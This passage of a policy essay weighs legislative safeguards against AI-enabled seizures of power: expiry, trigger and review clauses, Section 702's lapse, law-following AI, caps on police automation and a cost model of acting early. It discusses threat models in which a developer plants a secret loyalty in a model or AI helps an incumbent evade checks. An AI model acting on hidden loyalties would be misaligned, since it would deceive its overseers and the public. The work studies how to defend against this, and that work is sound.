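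Secret changes would be worse than either. The appeals court was right that whoever trains the next version of a model influences what it will do. This applies to every AI supplier, including those that accept "any lawful use". A company that planned to betray the government would probably sign any contract it was offered. Removing a supplier for stating its limits therefore does little to protect the army from hidden loyalties, and could favour a supplier that hides its intentions better.

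The army can reduce its dependence on any one executive by buying from several companies and testing every model itself. But competition among suppliers also weakens the limits they place on the government, because the defense department can buy from whichever company sets the fewest. Limits set by companies can't fully solve both problems. A law that applies to all the suppliers and to the department could keep the competition without letting the least demanding company set the rules.

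## Safeguards with triggers, expiry dates and built-in review

A law that binds the Pentagon and all its AI suppliers would still face the Collingridge dilemma. Legislators can try to get around it with three kinds of clause. A *trigger clause* takes effect only when a stated condition is met. A *sunset clause* makes a provision lapse on a set date unless legislators renew it. A *review clause* requires someone to evaluate the law and report back. All three fit Collingridge's advice to prefer choices that are easy to correct.

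### Triggers in AI policy

AI companies adopted triggers before most legislatures did. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky describes companies' promises to have certain protections in place if a model gains a particular dangerous ability. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a biological weapon, the company would have to make it very hard for anyone to get that help from the model. People can agree to such a commitment even if they disagree about whether such a model is coming.

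In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 under one of its own commitments. It hadn't established that the model was past the threshold for helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it couldn't rule this out. That is a sensible way to use a trigger when the tests are uncertain, but Anthropic both wrote the threshold and judged the results. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

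Laws mostly use a cruder trigger, the amount of computation used to train a model. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act (2024), a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) in total. The developer then has to notify the European Commission within two weeks. It also has to test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

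Computation is easy to count, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token, or fragment of text, times the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

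That is only a third of the European threshold, yet V3 performed about as well as some of the best models of the time. The Act allows for this problem by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold and change the threshold itself. California's law requires a state department to recommend updates every year.

How long a trigger lasts also depends on who can repeal it. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

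### Four choices in any trigger

Whoever writes a trigger has to decide what to measure, who measures it, who declares that the condition has come true, and what follows automatically. The AI Act's trigger concerns the model itself, so it would treat a model the same way whether it worked for a hospital or for a president's bodyguard. A trigger against power grabs would have to measure something closer to the danger, such as how many people the government still needs. An older American law, the War Powers Resolution, is a useful comparison because the person it restrains is the president:

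| Choice | EU AI Act | War Powers Resolution | Hypothetical trigger for police automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Computation used in training | Whether US forces are in hostilities | Trained officers who can work without AI |
| Who measures | The developer | The president | The legislature's auditor |
| Who declares the condition met | The developer or the Commission | In practice, the president | The auditor, in a published count |
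| What follows | Duties to test and secure the model | A 60-day limit | A freeze on further automation |

The War Powers Resolution starts its 60-day clock when the president reports, or should have reported, that forces have entered hostilities. Presidents sent Congress more than a hundred reports in the law's first four decades. Only one, Gerald Ford's in 1975 on the rescue of a captured merchant ship, cited the provision that starts the clock. The others used vaguer wording, and Congress rarely insisted on anything more specific.

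Federal agencies that removed the "high-impact" label from their AI systems also decided for themselves whether the rules covered them. A police automation trigger based on the number of human officers would fail in the same way if the police chief counted them. It would also need a consequence that takes effect without another decision. If a low count only led to a hearing, the agency could keep replacing officers while the committee scheduled it.

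### The lapse of Section 215

An expiry date makes a power lapse if no one acts, so its supporters need a majority to keep it, instead of its opponents needing one to remove it.

Congress attached an expiry date to Section 215 of the 2001 Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records in secret with approval from the FISA court. Section 215 was the basis for the phone records programme that Congress ended in 2015 after Snowden's leak. Congress kept a narrower version, which came up for renewal on March 15, 2020. The House passed a renewal in time, but the Senate did not.

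Two months later the Senate passed its own version, after an amendment requiring a warrant for people's browsing history fell one vote short of the 60 it needed. Trump then threatened a veto, the House cancelled its vote, and the power was not renewed. Investigators could still use it for cases that had begun before the deadline.

This is one of the clearest cases of an expiry date removing a surveillance power, but few people fought hard to keep it. The NSA had already stopped collecting phone records under the narrower version. The government's privacy board found that this programme had cost $100 million over four years and had only twice given the FBI information it didn't already have.

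### Section 702 and its renewals

Section 702, which authorises surveillance of foreigners abroad through American communications companies, is a harder test because intelligence agencies rely on it heavily. Officials say it contributes to more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefings, and it had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

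Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that Congress has set a new expiry date at each renewal and has mostly used renewals to amend the law. The 2024 renewal banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target and tightened the rules on FBI searches for politicians and journalists. But it also expanded the power by adding drug trafficking to its purposes and letting the government demand help from many more companies. The privacy advocate Elizabeth Goitein (2026) told Congress that the new wording covered a "dizzying range" of them. An expiry date therefore gives both the agencies' supporters and their critics a chance to renegotiate the law, and either side can gain.

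Renewal debates also need good evidence. The FBI reports that its searches for Americans' communications fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, which looks like a large success for the reforms. Goitein replies that the FBI failed to track all its searches, so the real number may be much higher. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit* (2026) reports that two years after Congress made 56 changes to the law, supporters and critics could not agree on what the figures meant.

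The 2024 renewal of Section 702 lasted until April 2026, and Congress then extended it to June 12. Renewal became much harder when Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyal housing official, to oversee the intelligence agencies, and many Democrats withdrew their support (CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026)). The House rejected another extension on June 11. Section 702 lapsed the next day for the first time since Congress passed it in 2008, as EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) had predicted.

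Surveillance under Section 702 continued after the law lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a transition clause keeps existing court approvals in force until they expire. The FISA court had reportedly approved another year of surveillance in March, and Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives the last day as March 17, 2027. Until then, companies that refuse to cooperate risk fines of $250,000 a day, according to Michigan Public (2026). The clause therefore lets the government keep the power for nine months after the lapse, and an agency that knows a deadline is coming can get a new approval just before it.

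Such a clause makes sense because cutting off surveillance overnight could leave real threats unmonitored. Partly because of the clause, a former NSA lawyer could say that the lapse was clearly not a "horrific risk", though the lawyer also called it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could avoid (WNYC's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*).

In June the Republican chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees asked the secretary of state to have an executive order drafted, if necessary, to authorise surveillance that would fill the gap left by the lapse. George W. Bush had similarly authorised surveillance under his own claimed authority before Congress passed Section 702. An expiry date on a statute does little to limit the president if he can claim the same power without the statute.

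Democrats won both houses in the November midterm elections, and supporters of Section 702 wanted to renew it before the new Congress met. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, warned that in the new year "it's going to be a very different 702". More than 25 civil society groups objected to this plan. As of November 18, negotiators had not decided whether the defence bill would include the renewal.

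### The National Emergencies Act

Expiry dates work even less well when the official who holds the power can renew it. In 1973 a Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933, and that about 470 laws gave the president extra powers during an emergency. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which each emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Congress also gave itself a legislative veto, which let a majority in both houses end an emergency without the president's signature.

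In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case, the Supreme Court held that Congress can't use legislative vetoes of this kind. Congress can change someone's legal rights only by passing a measure in both houses and presenting it to the president, who may veto it. Congress amended the Act in 1985 to follow the ruling. Since then, a president who wants to keep an emergency in force has needed the support of only 34 senators, enough to block a veto override.

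Trump used this advantage in 2019, after he declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. Both houses voted to end it, with 59 senators in favour. Under the original Act, those votes would have ended the emergency, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him.

The Act also required Congress to consider every six months whether each emergency should end, but Congress ignored this requirement for more than 40 years. When Rozenshtein gave his lecture in October 2025, more than 40 emergencies were in force. The oldest dated from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979.

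A better design would end each emergency after 30 days unless Congress passed a law to continue it. *Chadha* wouldn't prevent this, because the emergency would end without a legislative veto. India adopted something similar in 1978. Several American bills have proposed this design, but a president would have to sign one or Congress would have to override a presidential veto.

### Why powers should expire and limits should not

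An expiry date on a government power protects people because the power ends if nobody acts. But putting an expiry date on a limit weakens the protection, because a president who wants to be free of the limit only has to block its renewal. If each renewal succeeds with probability 0.9, a limit that expires every two years has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving ten renewals over twenty years. The independent counsel law was one such limit, and Congress let it lapse after both parties had come to resent it.

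Drafters can let a safeguard expire by accident, because one law often contains both powers and limits. Section 702 was part of Title VII of FISA, all of which lapsed in June 2026. Title VII also included Section 704, which required a court order before the government targeted Americans abroad. Before 2008 the attorney general could approve such surveillance alone. Congress should have made the court-order requirement permanent and let only the surveillance power expire.

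Limits that might turn out to be badly wrong are an exception. A rule that forbids the police from using any AI model above a certain size could soon ban ordinary office software. But a compulsory review with a vote on amendments can fix such a rule without removing it by default.

### Laws that test themselves

In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), the legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás distinguishes laws that merely expire from experimental laws. An experimental law applies to part of a country or population for a fixed time, so that evaluators can compare results with and without it. Legislators then decide whether to extend, change or drop it. For example, a police force could give AI dispatch software to ten districts and compare them with ten similar districts that don't have it.

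The comparison is useful only if legislators wait for it. In 2019 France began a three-year trial of criminal courts in which professional judges replaced juries for some serious crimes. In November 2021, before the trial had ended, Parliament voted to extend these courts to the whole country.

In France, a mixed evaluation didn't stop parliament from voting to extend a trial of AI surveillance. A law for the 2024 Paris Olympics let the police test software that looks for unusual events in camera footage. The trial was due to end in March 2025. Before the official evaluation was out, the government said it favoured keeping the system. The evaluators then found that the software was fairly good at detecting people in forbidden areas but poor at spotting abandoned objects. Parliament passed the extension as a clause added to a bill on transport security. In April 2025 the Constitutional Council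 struck the clause down because it was unrelated to the original bill, which blocked the extension at least for a while.

Regular reviews of whole agencies have a similar record. About three dozen American states adopted them after Colorado did in 1976, and roughly a dozen had dropped or suspended theirs by 1990. The reviews took a lot of work and rarely led a state to close a large agency. Texas kept its system, which has a permanent staff and has abolished or merged dozens of agencies. The reforms after Watergate also lasted longer when they had their own staff.

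Experiments also have a weakness as protection against power grabs, because they can't show what a later president will order. A two-year trial can establish whether the software refuses unlawful orders in tests, or whether the agency keeps proper logs. But evaluators may correctly report that nobody misused the system simply because the incumbent behaved well during the trial.

### The 2027 defence bill

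Congress already reviews the military every year through the National Defense Authorization Act. The act for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI and a standard way of assessing models, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The bill for 2027 could go much further. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the version the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10.

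That version would put the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard into law, so the secretary of war couldn't rewrite it alone. It would also make the standard more specific by requiring that people be able to supervise and stop an autonomous weapon, and that the weapon keep records of how it selected targets. The military would record failures and near misses in a central database. AI could never make the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The same text directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, so the committee wanted wider use of both under firmer rules.

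A review clause depends on the reviewer having enough funding to do the review. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that the systems work as intended, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office by two-thirds.

The committee's text is weaker on domestic surveillance. It follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The Arms Control Association finds it less specific on this issue than proposals from other Democratic senators, including Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly. The groups opposing a quick renewal of Section 702 want stronger protections: a court order before officials search Americans' messages and an end to government purchases of personal data from brokers. The purchase ban matters more for AI because it would address Anthropic's worry about software that combines bought records.

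The bill has had unusual trouble passing. On July 14 Senate Democrats blocked debate on it, as the vote was 50 to 46 in favour, short of the 60 needed (LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026)). The House passed its own version on July 22 by 216 to 212. Lee reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026) that most Democrats voted no because of the war in Iran. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress to include strong limits on military AI in the final text. Negotiators from the two chambers were still working on that text in mid-November.

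### AI that follows the law

Another proposal would build the safeguard into the software. A *law-following AI* is an agent trained to refuse illegal actions even when the person in charge orders them. Suppose a White House aide tells the tax agency's AI to audit an opposition donor. Federal law forbids the president's staff to request an audit of a particular taxpayer, so the agent should refuse. Such refusals would restore some of the protection lost when AI replaces officials who might have said no.

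Cullen O'Keefe, who helped develop the idea, also describes its main weakness in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026). He points out that the law always has gaps and that clever AI systems will be good at finding them. His example is a system that combines the government's data to look for crimes and would probably find thousands of real ones. A malicious government could have it examine opponents closely and ignore allies, and each prosecution might be lawful on its own.

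Someone also has to tell the AI what the law is. In February 2025 Trump ordered executive branch employees to treat the president's and the attorney general's interpretations of the law as controlling. An agent trained on that rule would have complied with Bush's secret surveillance, which his Justice Department considered legal. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress should reform the Justice Department office that writes such legal opinions. Developers could instead train agents to stop and alert a court when an order depends on a disputed or secret interpretation. That would slow the government down, and the developers would still have to decide what counts as disputed.

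O'Keefe therefore wants Congress to approve the most dangerous systems one at a time, much as the Senate confirms senior officials. Congress would first ban AI from a list of uses, such as criminal investigations, prosecutions and domestic military deployments, but exempt narrow tools and testing. For any other system, the president would have to submit a detailed plan with test results, and Congress would have to pass a law allowing that system, perhaps with an expiry date. A new office would give each party its own technical staff.

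This avoids having to predict every design in advance. But a gridlocked Congress might leave useful systems waiting for years, which O'Keefe accepts is a reasonable objection. His scheme also focuses on the moment of approval, whereas an agency may become dangerous gradually, as its human staff leave.

### A clause for coercive agencies

An expiry date could deal with that slower change. The following clause is a draft for agencies that arrest, detain, prosecute or spy on people:

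1. The agency may replace human staff with AI only under an authority that lapses on June 30 of each odd-numbered year.
2. The legislature may renew the authority for two years, in a recorded vote on that question alone.
3. It may do so only after an independent auditor has tested whether the agency could do its essential work without AI, and has published the results.
4. If the authority lapses, the agency has one year to return the work to human staff.
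5. The duty to undergo audits never lapses.

The date is chosen for the United States, where elections fall in even-numbered years. It lets a newly elected Congress decide, instead of members who have just lost their seats. The vote has to stand alone because of what happened with Section 702 and the French cameras. The fifth rule keeps a limit from expiring along with the power.

### How a loyal majority would defeat it

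An incumbent with a loyal majority can renew an expiring authority. The 1933 law that let Adolf Hitler's cabinet legislate without parliament was set to expire on April 1, 1937. By then the Nazis controlled the Reichstag, which renewed the law in 1937 and 1939. Hitler extended it by decree in 1943.

The clause is more useful when the majority is thin. The House passed the 2027 defence bill by four votes, so two members changing sides would have produced a tie and defeated it. A damning audit could plausibly change two votes but is unlikely to change forty.

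Requiring a two-thirds vote for renewal would bring the opposition into the decision, but it would also let a minority shut down a system that works well or demand favours for keeping it. In the United States, only a constitutional amendment could stop a later simple majority from repealing the two-thirds rule. Repeal would at least be public, which is what Forethought wants from a safeguard that can't be made permanent.

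A patient incumbent would make a lapse unthinkable. Suppose the agency needs 10,000 officers and can train 1,000 a year. If AI has replaced 4,000 of them, returning the work to people takes four years, and the clause allows one. No legislature would leave a country without police for three years, so it would renew the authority whatever the auditor found. The clause therefore needs a sixth rule, a permanent cap on how many posts AI can fill:

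posts filled by AI ≤ officers trained per year × years allowed after a lapse

With one year allowed, the cap is 1,000 posts. Allowing two years would double the cap, but a usurper could then keep using the machines for two years after losing the vote. The auditor would also have to measure training capacity each time, because otherwise the incumbent could close the police academy and keep the old cap.

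This cap has a serious drawback because it would stop the agency from automating more than a tenth of its posts, even if AI did the work better and treated suspects more fairly. Legislators could exempt work that has little to do with coercion, such as payroll, and apply the cap to staff who make arrests, run detention cells or choose surveillance targets.

The incumbent would have other ways to defeat the clause:

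| Move | Repair | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the auditor or cut the audit budget | Without a published audit, the authority lapses | The incumbent may install a friendly auditor |
| Keep officers on the payroll with nothing to do | Hold unannounced drills without AI | A friendly auditor can make the drills easy |
| Give the work to a contractor or another agency | Apply the clause to the work, whoever does it | Courts have to decide borderline cases |
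| Declare an emergency and suspend the clause | Allow no emergency exception | In a real disaster, the police may need more AI than the cap allows |
| Ignore the lapse | Punish officials and suppliers who keep the systems running | Prosecutors may answer to the incumbent |

O'Keefe proposes penalties like those in the last row for his own scheme. They would probably influence suppliers more than officials, since a president can pardon federal crimes but can't easily protect a company from shareholders, foreign courts or the loss of contracts under a later government.

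Software could also enforce the lapse. Developers could build the agency's AI to stop replacing staff after June 30 unless it received a code that a court releases once the legislature has voted. An incumbent who ignored the vote would then need engineers to remove the lock, which would take time and create witnesses. But if the court lost the code or a hacker blocked it, part of the police could shut down overnight. The one-year handover would therefore have to apply to the lock too, so that trained officers replaced the AI in stages as they became available.

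## Weighing false alarms against missed threats

Every safeguard has drawbacks even if nobody ever tries to seize power. The cap on police automation, for example, would keep people in jobs that software might do better. Lawmakers respond to a false alarm if they adopt the cap when nobody is plotting, and they miss a threat if they wait when somebody is. They can use a simple model to compare the two mistakes and see which disputed numbers matter most.

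### The decision rule

The model has five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that there is a real threat.
- *L* is the loss from a successful seizure.
- *C* is the cost of the safeguards.
- *r* is the share of the risk that the safeguards remove.
- *w* is the warning probability, the chance that a real threat gives a useful warning first.

Lawmakers can adopt the safeguards now, or wait and adopt them only after a warning:

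| | No real threat | Real threat with a useful warning | Real threat without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 − *p* | *pw* | *p*(1 − *w*) |
| Cost of acting now | *C* | *C* + (1 − *r*)*L* | *C* + (1 − *r*)*L* |
| Cost of waiting | 0 | *C* + (1 − *r*)*L* | *L* |

Multiplying each cost by its probability and adding them up gives the expected cost of each choice:

- acting now: *C* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*
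- waiting: *p*[*w*(*C* + (1 − *r*)*L*) + (1 − *w*)*L*]

The second line multiplies out to *pwC* + *p*(1 − *wr*)*L*. Acting is better if this is larger than the first line. Subtracting *p*(1 − *r*)*L* and *pwC* from both sides leaves the rule to act now if

*p*(1 − *w*)*rL* > *C*(1 − *pw*)

The left side is the loss that early safeguards prevent when no useful warning comes. The right side is the burden lawmakers expect to avoid by waiting, since they adopt the safeguards later only if they get a useful warning of a real threat.

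Suppose *p* = 0.05, *L* = 1,000, *C* = 5 and *r* = 0.3. If *w* = 0.5, the left side is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 7.5 and the right side is 5 × (1 − 0.025) = 4.875, so lawmakers should act. If *w* = 0.8, the left side falls to 3 and the right side to 4.8, so they should wait. Waiting becomes the better choice once *w* exceeds about 0.68.

These numbers are illustrative. Only the ratio of *L* to *C* affects the decision, so the units don't matter. Here, a seizure is 200 times as bad as paying for the safeguards.

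A warning probability of 0.68 would be hard to reach. The record of past coups puts its ceiling at about 0.5, and the earlier example gave 0.3. At that value the sides are 10.5 and 4.925, which looks like a comfortable case for acting. But changing any one of the other inputs can reverse it:

| Change, with *w* = 0.3 | Left side | Right side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 | 4.9 | Act |
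| *p* falls from 0.05 to 0.02 | 4.2 | 5.0 | Wait |
| *L* falls from 1,000 to 400 | 4.2 | 4.9 | Wait |
| *C* rises from 5 to 12 | 10.5 | 11.8 | Wait |
| *r* falls from 0.3 to 0.1 | 3.5 | 4.9 | Wait |

The rule also assumes that safeguards work equally well whether lawmakers write them before or after a warning. People who prefer to wait can fairly object that a failed attempt teaches lawmakers what to guard against. If safeguards written after a warning removed 50% of the risk instead of 30%, waiting would become the better choice once *w* exceeded about 0.40. This lowers the threshold considerably, but acting early would still be better at a *w* of 0.3. The calculation also slightly overstates the case for waiting, because lawmakers who act early can improve their safeguards after a warning too.

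Forethought is much more optimistic about *r*. It believes countermeasures could reduce the risk to very low levels if work on them started right away, which would put *r* close to 1. With *r* = 0.9, waiting would be better only if *w* were above 0.89. But Forethought's claim is about a whole programme of measures in companies and governments, so a legislature that passes two of them shouldn't expect the same result.

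### When a safeguard adds to the risk

An incumbent may turn a safeguard to their own use, so *r* can be negative. Suppose a licensing agency removes 30% of the risk if it works as intended and increases the risk by 50% if an incumbent captures it. If the chance of capture is *k*, then

*r* = 0.3(1 − *k*) − 0.5*k* = 0.3 − 0.8*k*

This is negative when *k* is above 37.5%. In the earlier example of ten successive governments, each with a 5% chance of abusing a power, *k* was about 40%.

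If *r* is negative, the left side of the rule is negative while the right side is always positive, so no value of *L* can justify the safeguard. A larger *L* makes the safeguard worse, because it multiplies the extra risk. So people who say that a lasting dictatorship would be terrible enough to justify almost any precaution still have to show that their precaution makes such a dictatorship less likely.

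### Estimates of the risk

Few estimates of *p* have been published. Tom Davidson of Forethought gave AXRP a figure of about 10% for an AI-enabled coup in the United States, but called it "very made up".

He thinks it likely that a few companies will develop the most powerful AI, that few effective checks restrain their chief executives, and that executives will use AI to gain some extra influence. He is less sure that one of them would do something as extreme as planting a secret loyalty, or that it would work. Two such steps at 40% each multiply to 16%, which he treats as roughly in the range of 10%. He wonders whether the figure should be higher, since a president could also attempt a coup.

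The result depends heavily on the probability assigned to each step. At 20% each, it is 4%, and at 60% each, it is 36%. Davidson's figure also allows for the possibility that the world recognizes the danger and adopts checks in time. His estimate of *p*, the chance of a threat if lawmakers do nothing beforehand, would therefore presumably be higher.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson argued that military coups have been common where people could get away with them, and that democracy has been the exception in history. This record is a reason to take the risk of AI-enabled power grabs seriously, but it is a weak basis for estimating their probability, because coups have been very rare in established democracies.

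With *w* = 0.3 and the other illustrative values, acting is better than waiting if *p* is above about 2.4%. Davidson's estimate is well above that. Someone who thinks *p* is 0.5% should wait, and no available evidence clearly shows which estimate is right.

### The value of keeping options open

Lawmakers may know more about the threat in a few years, so waiting has some value even if it is risky. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, examined how much waiting to learn more is worth when one of the choices can't be undone. Economists call this *quasi-option value*, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

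Suppose a city can automate its police dispatch this year or next year, but can't rehire its dispatchers afterwards. Automating this year gains the city $10 million immediately. From next year on, the system has a 60% chance of gaining the city $40 million in total and a 40% chance of losing it $30 million, which is an average gain of $12 million.

Automating now is therefore worth 10 + 12 = $22 million. If the city waits but expects to learn nothing, it will automate next year for an average gain of $12 million, so waiting is worse than automating now. But if it will know by then whether the system works, it can automate only in the good case, and waiting is worth 0.6 × 40 = $24 million. The quasi-option value is the difference that the information makes, 24 − 12 = $12 million, which is slightly more than the $10 million the city gives up by waiting.

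It isn't always enough to justify waiting. If the first year's gain were $13 million, the city should automate now. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) emphasises that Arrow and Fisher never claimed that irreversible actions are always wrong. They argued that people who ignore what they might learn later will commit themselves too readily.

The argument so far favours caution about AI, but regulation can also be hard to undo. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, explains that lasting damage is a reason to act early, while a policy's unrecoverable costs are a reason to wait.

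In his example, a pollution policy costs $2 billion and prevents damage worth $2.5 billion on average, so it would pass an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. But in ten years, people will know whether the pollution is much more or much less harmful than they now expect. This makes waiting worth $87 million more than acting now. If the pollution disappears half as fast, the damage lasts longer, and acting now is worth $162 million more than waiting.

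Economists disagree about whether sunk costs or irreversible damage usually matters more. Charles Sims finds, in an abstract, that sunk costs and political inflexibility often outweigh irreversible environmental damage. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reports that irreversible damage typically matters more in realistic climate models, which supports introducing a carbon tax soon.

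For power grabs, whether to act early or wait depends on the safeguard. A legislature that regrets a logging requirement can repeal it the next year and lose only the cost of the software. A licensing agency is harder to abolish because it has staff, and the companies that hold licences may want it to keep newcomers out. If an incumbent has used the agency to weaken rivals, its opponents may no longer be able to abolish it. Option value is therefore a reason to adopt reversible safeguards early and to wait longer before creating permanent powers.

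### Two models of adopting AI while learning about it

Economists have also asked how fast a society should adopt AI while it is still learning about the harms. Two well-known models imply nearly opposite answers.

In the first, from *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023), each sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If that happens, some sectors can't switch back, and the damage is proportional to how productive the technology has become. People learn simply because time passes, and each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely.

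They find that adoption should start slowly and speed up once people are fairly sure the technology is safe. In their numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, half the affected sectors can't switch back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%.

If it grows by 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years. A better technology should spread more slowly because it can do more damage, and because a short delay sacrifices little compared with the huge benefits that come later.

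The 20% figure is weakly supported, and it isn't an estimate of the risk of a power grab. Acemoglu and Lensman took the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts, about 10%, and doubled it to include lesser disasters.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that people discover harms only by using AI, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. His model has two periods. AI brings a benefit *b* and, if it is harmful, also a larger damage *d*.

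Suppose *b* = 1, *d* = 3, the chance that AI is harmful is 35%, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. AI then loses a little on average in the first period, since 1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.05. The expected gains over both periods are:

| First-period adoption | If people can reverse it | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| None in either period | 0 | 0 |
| 46% | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0.54 | −0.10 |

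If adoption is reversible, the best plan is to adopt AI everywhere at once, find out whether it is harmful, and stop if it is. If adoption is irreversible, adopting AI everywhere is a mistake, but a large trial is still better than no adoption. More generally, Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn should make optimists more cautious and can make pessimists more willing to experiment.

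So the models differ mainly in where they assume knowledge comes from. Gans calls the first kind "lab learning" and the second learning by doing. Fisher and Hanemann drew the same distinction in 1985, between biologists who can study a forest without cutting it down and an oil company that has to drill to find out how much oil there is. They thought the biologists' kind of learning was often more relevant to environmental harm, but said this was an empirical question.

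Institutions can learn some of what they need to know about AI-enabled power grabs in a laboratory, by testing AI systems for hidden loyalties and obedience to unlawful orders. They can answer other questions only through real use, such as whether a committee reads the logs it receives. An agency that issues building permits is a good place to test this, because a mistake there won't take away anyone's vote.

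Both models make two assumptions that fit power grabs badly. The first is that time without a disaster is evidence of lower risk. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, disasters arrive at random, so twenty years without one would cut the estimated risk from 20% to about 8%. But a plotter chooses when to act and may be waiting for better AI, so the same twenty years would be much less reassuring. The second assumption is that a planner who cares about the whole society is still in charge after the harm appears, but a successful seizure could remove that planner.

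Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning. They consider a company that knows more than the regulator about the technology and may care less about the harm. They show that an *adaptive speed limit* gives the best guarantee against the worst case. This is a cap on how far the technology can spread in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. It is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow later, which matters if nobody can force the regulator to keep a promise.

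A legislature could use the same idea for coercive agencies. It might cap a police force's automation at 200 posts a year, raise the cap after a clean audit, and stop further automation after a bad one. But the proof assumes that the regulator shares society's interests, so the cap may offer no protection if the president sets it for the president's own police.

### When large stakes seem to justify anything

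The decision rule has the uncomfortable implication that a large enough *L* can justify any cost, as long as *r* is positive and a warning isn't certain. Suppose the chance of a real threat is one in a million. With *w* = 0.3, *r* = 0.3 and *C* = 5, acting is still right if *L* is above about 24 million. Someone who counts everyone who might live under a dictatorship lasting millions of years can easily reach that number. Philosophers call the extreme form of this problem *Pascal's mugging*.

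An opponent could use the same argument against the safeguard by claiming a one-in-a-million chance that it leads to the same endless dictatorship. When *L* is enormous, the decision depends almost entirely on whether the safeguard lowers or raises the risk, and people may have very little evidence about which it does.

One reply is that losses have a limit. If no seizure can count as worse than 1,000, a one-in-a-million chance of one can't justify spending 5. Acemoglu and Lensman note that in a related model by Charles Jones, in which AI could cause human extinction, the decision to use AI depends crucially on whether the value people get from consumption has an upper limit. A limit prevents the most extreme conclusions, but there is no obvious way to choose it. It also makes little difference when *p* is 5% or 10%, because the case for acting then doesn't need an enormous *L*.

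*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains another approach, *minimax regret*, which does not use probabilities. The *regret* of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have in the same circumstances. Minimax regret selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. It differs from the maximin rule that some defenders of precaution use.

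Suppose a drastic safeguard costs 400 and removes 70% of a possible loss of 1,000:

| | Cost if no threat | Cost if threat | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 400 | 700 | 400 |
| Wait | 0 | 1,000 | 300 |

Maximin favours acting, because the worst-case loss is 700 from acting and 1,000 from waiting. Minimax regret favours waiting, because it also counts the 400 that lawmakers would waste on a false alarm. But switching to minimax regret doesn't fully answer the objection. If *L* rises to 10,000, the regret from waiting rises to 6,600, and minimax regret also favours acting, however unlikely the threat is.

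The last reply is to give less weight to probabilities that have little support. A lawmaker who gave Davidson's 10% a tenth of its weight would use 1% and wait instead of accepting a loss of 5 from the safeguards. This is risky because plotters hide the evidence, so a poorly supported probability isn't necessarily low.

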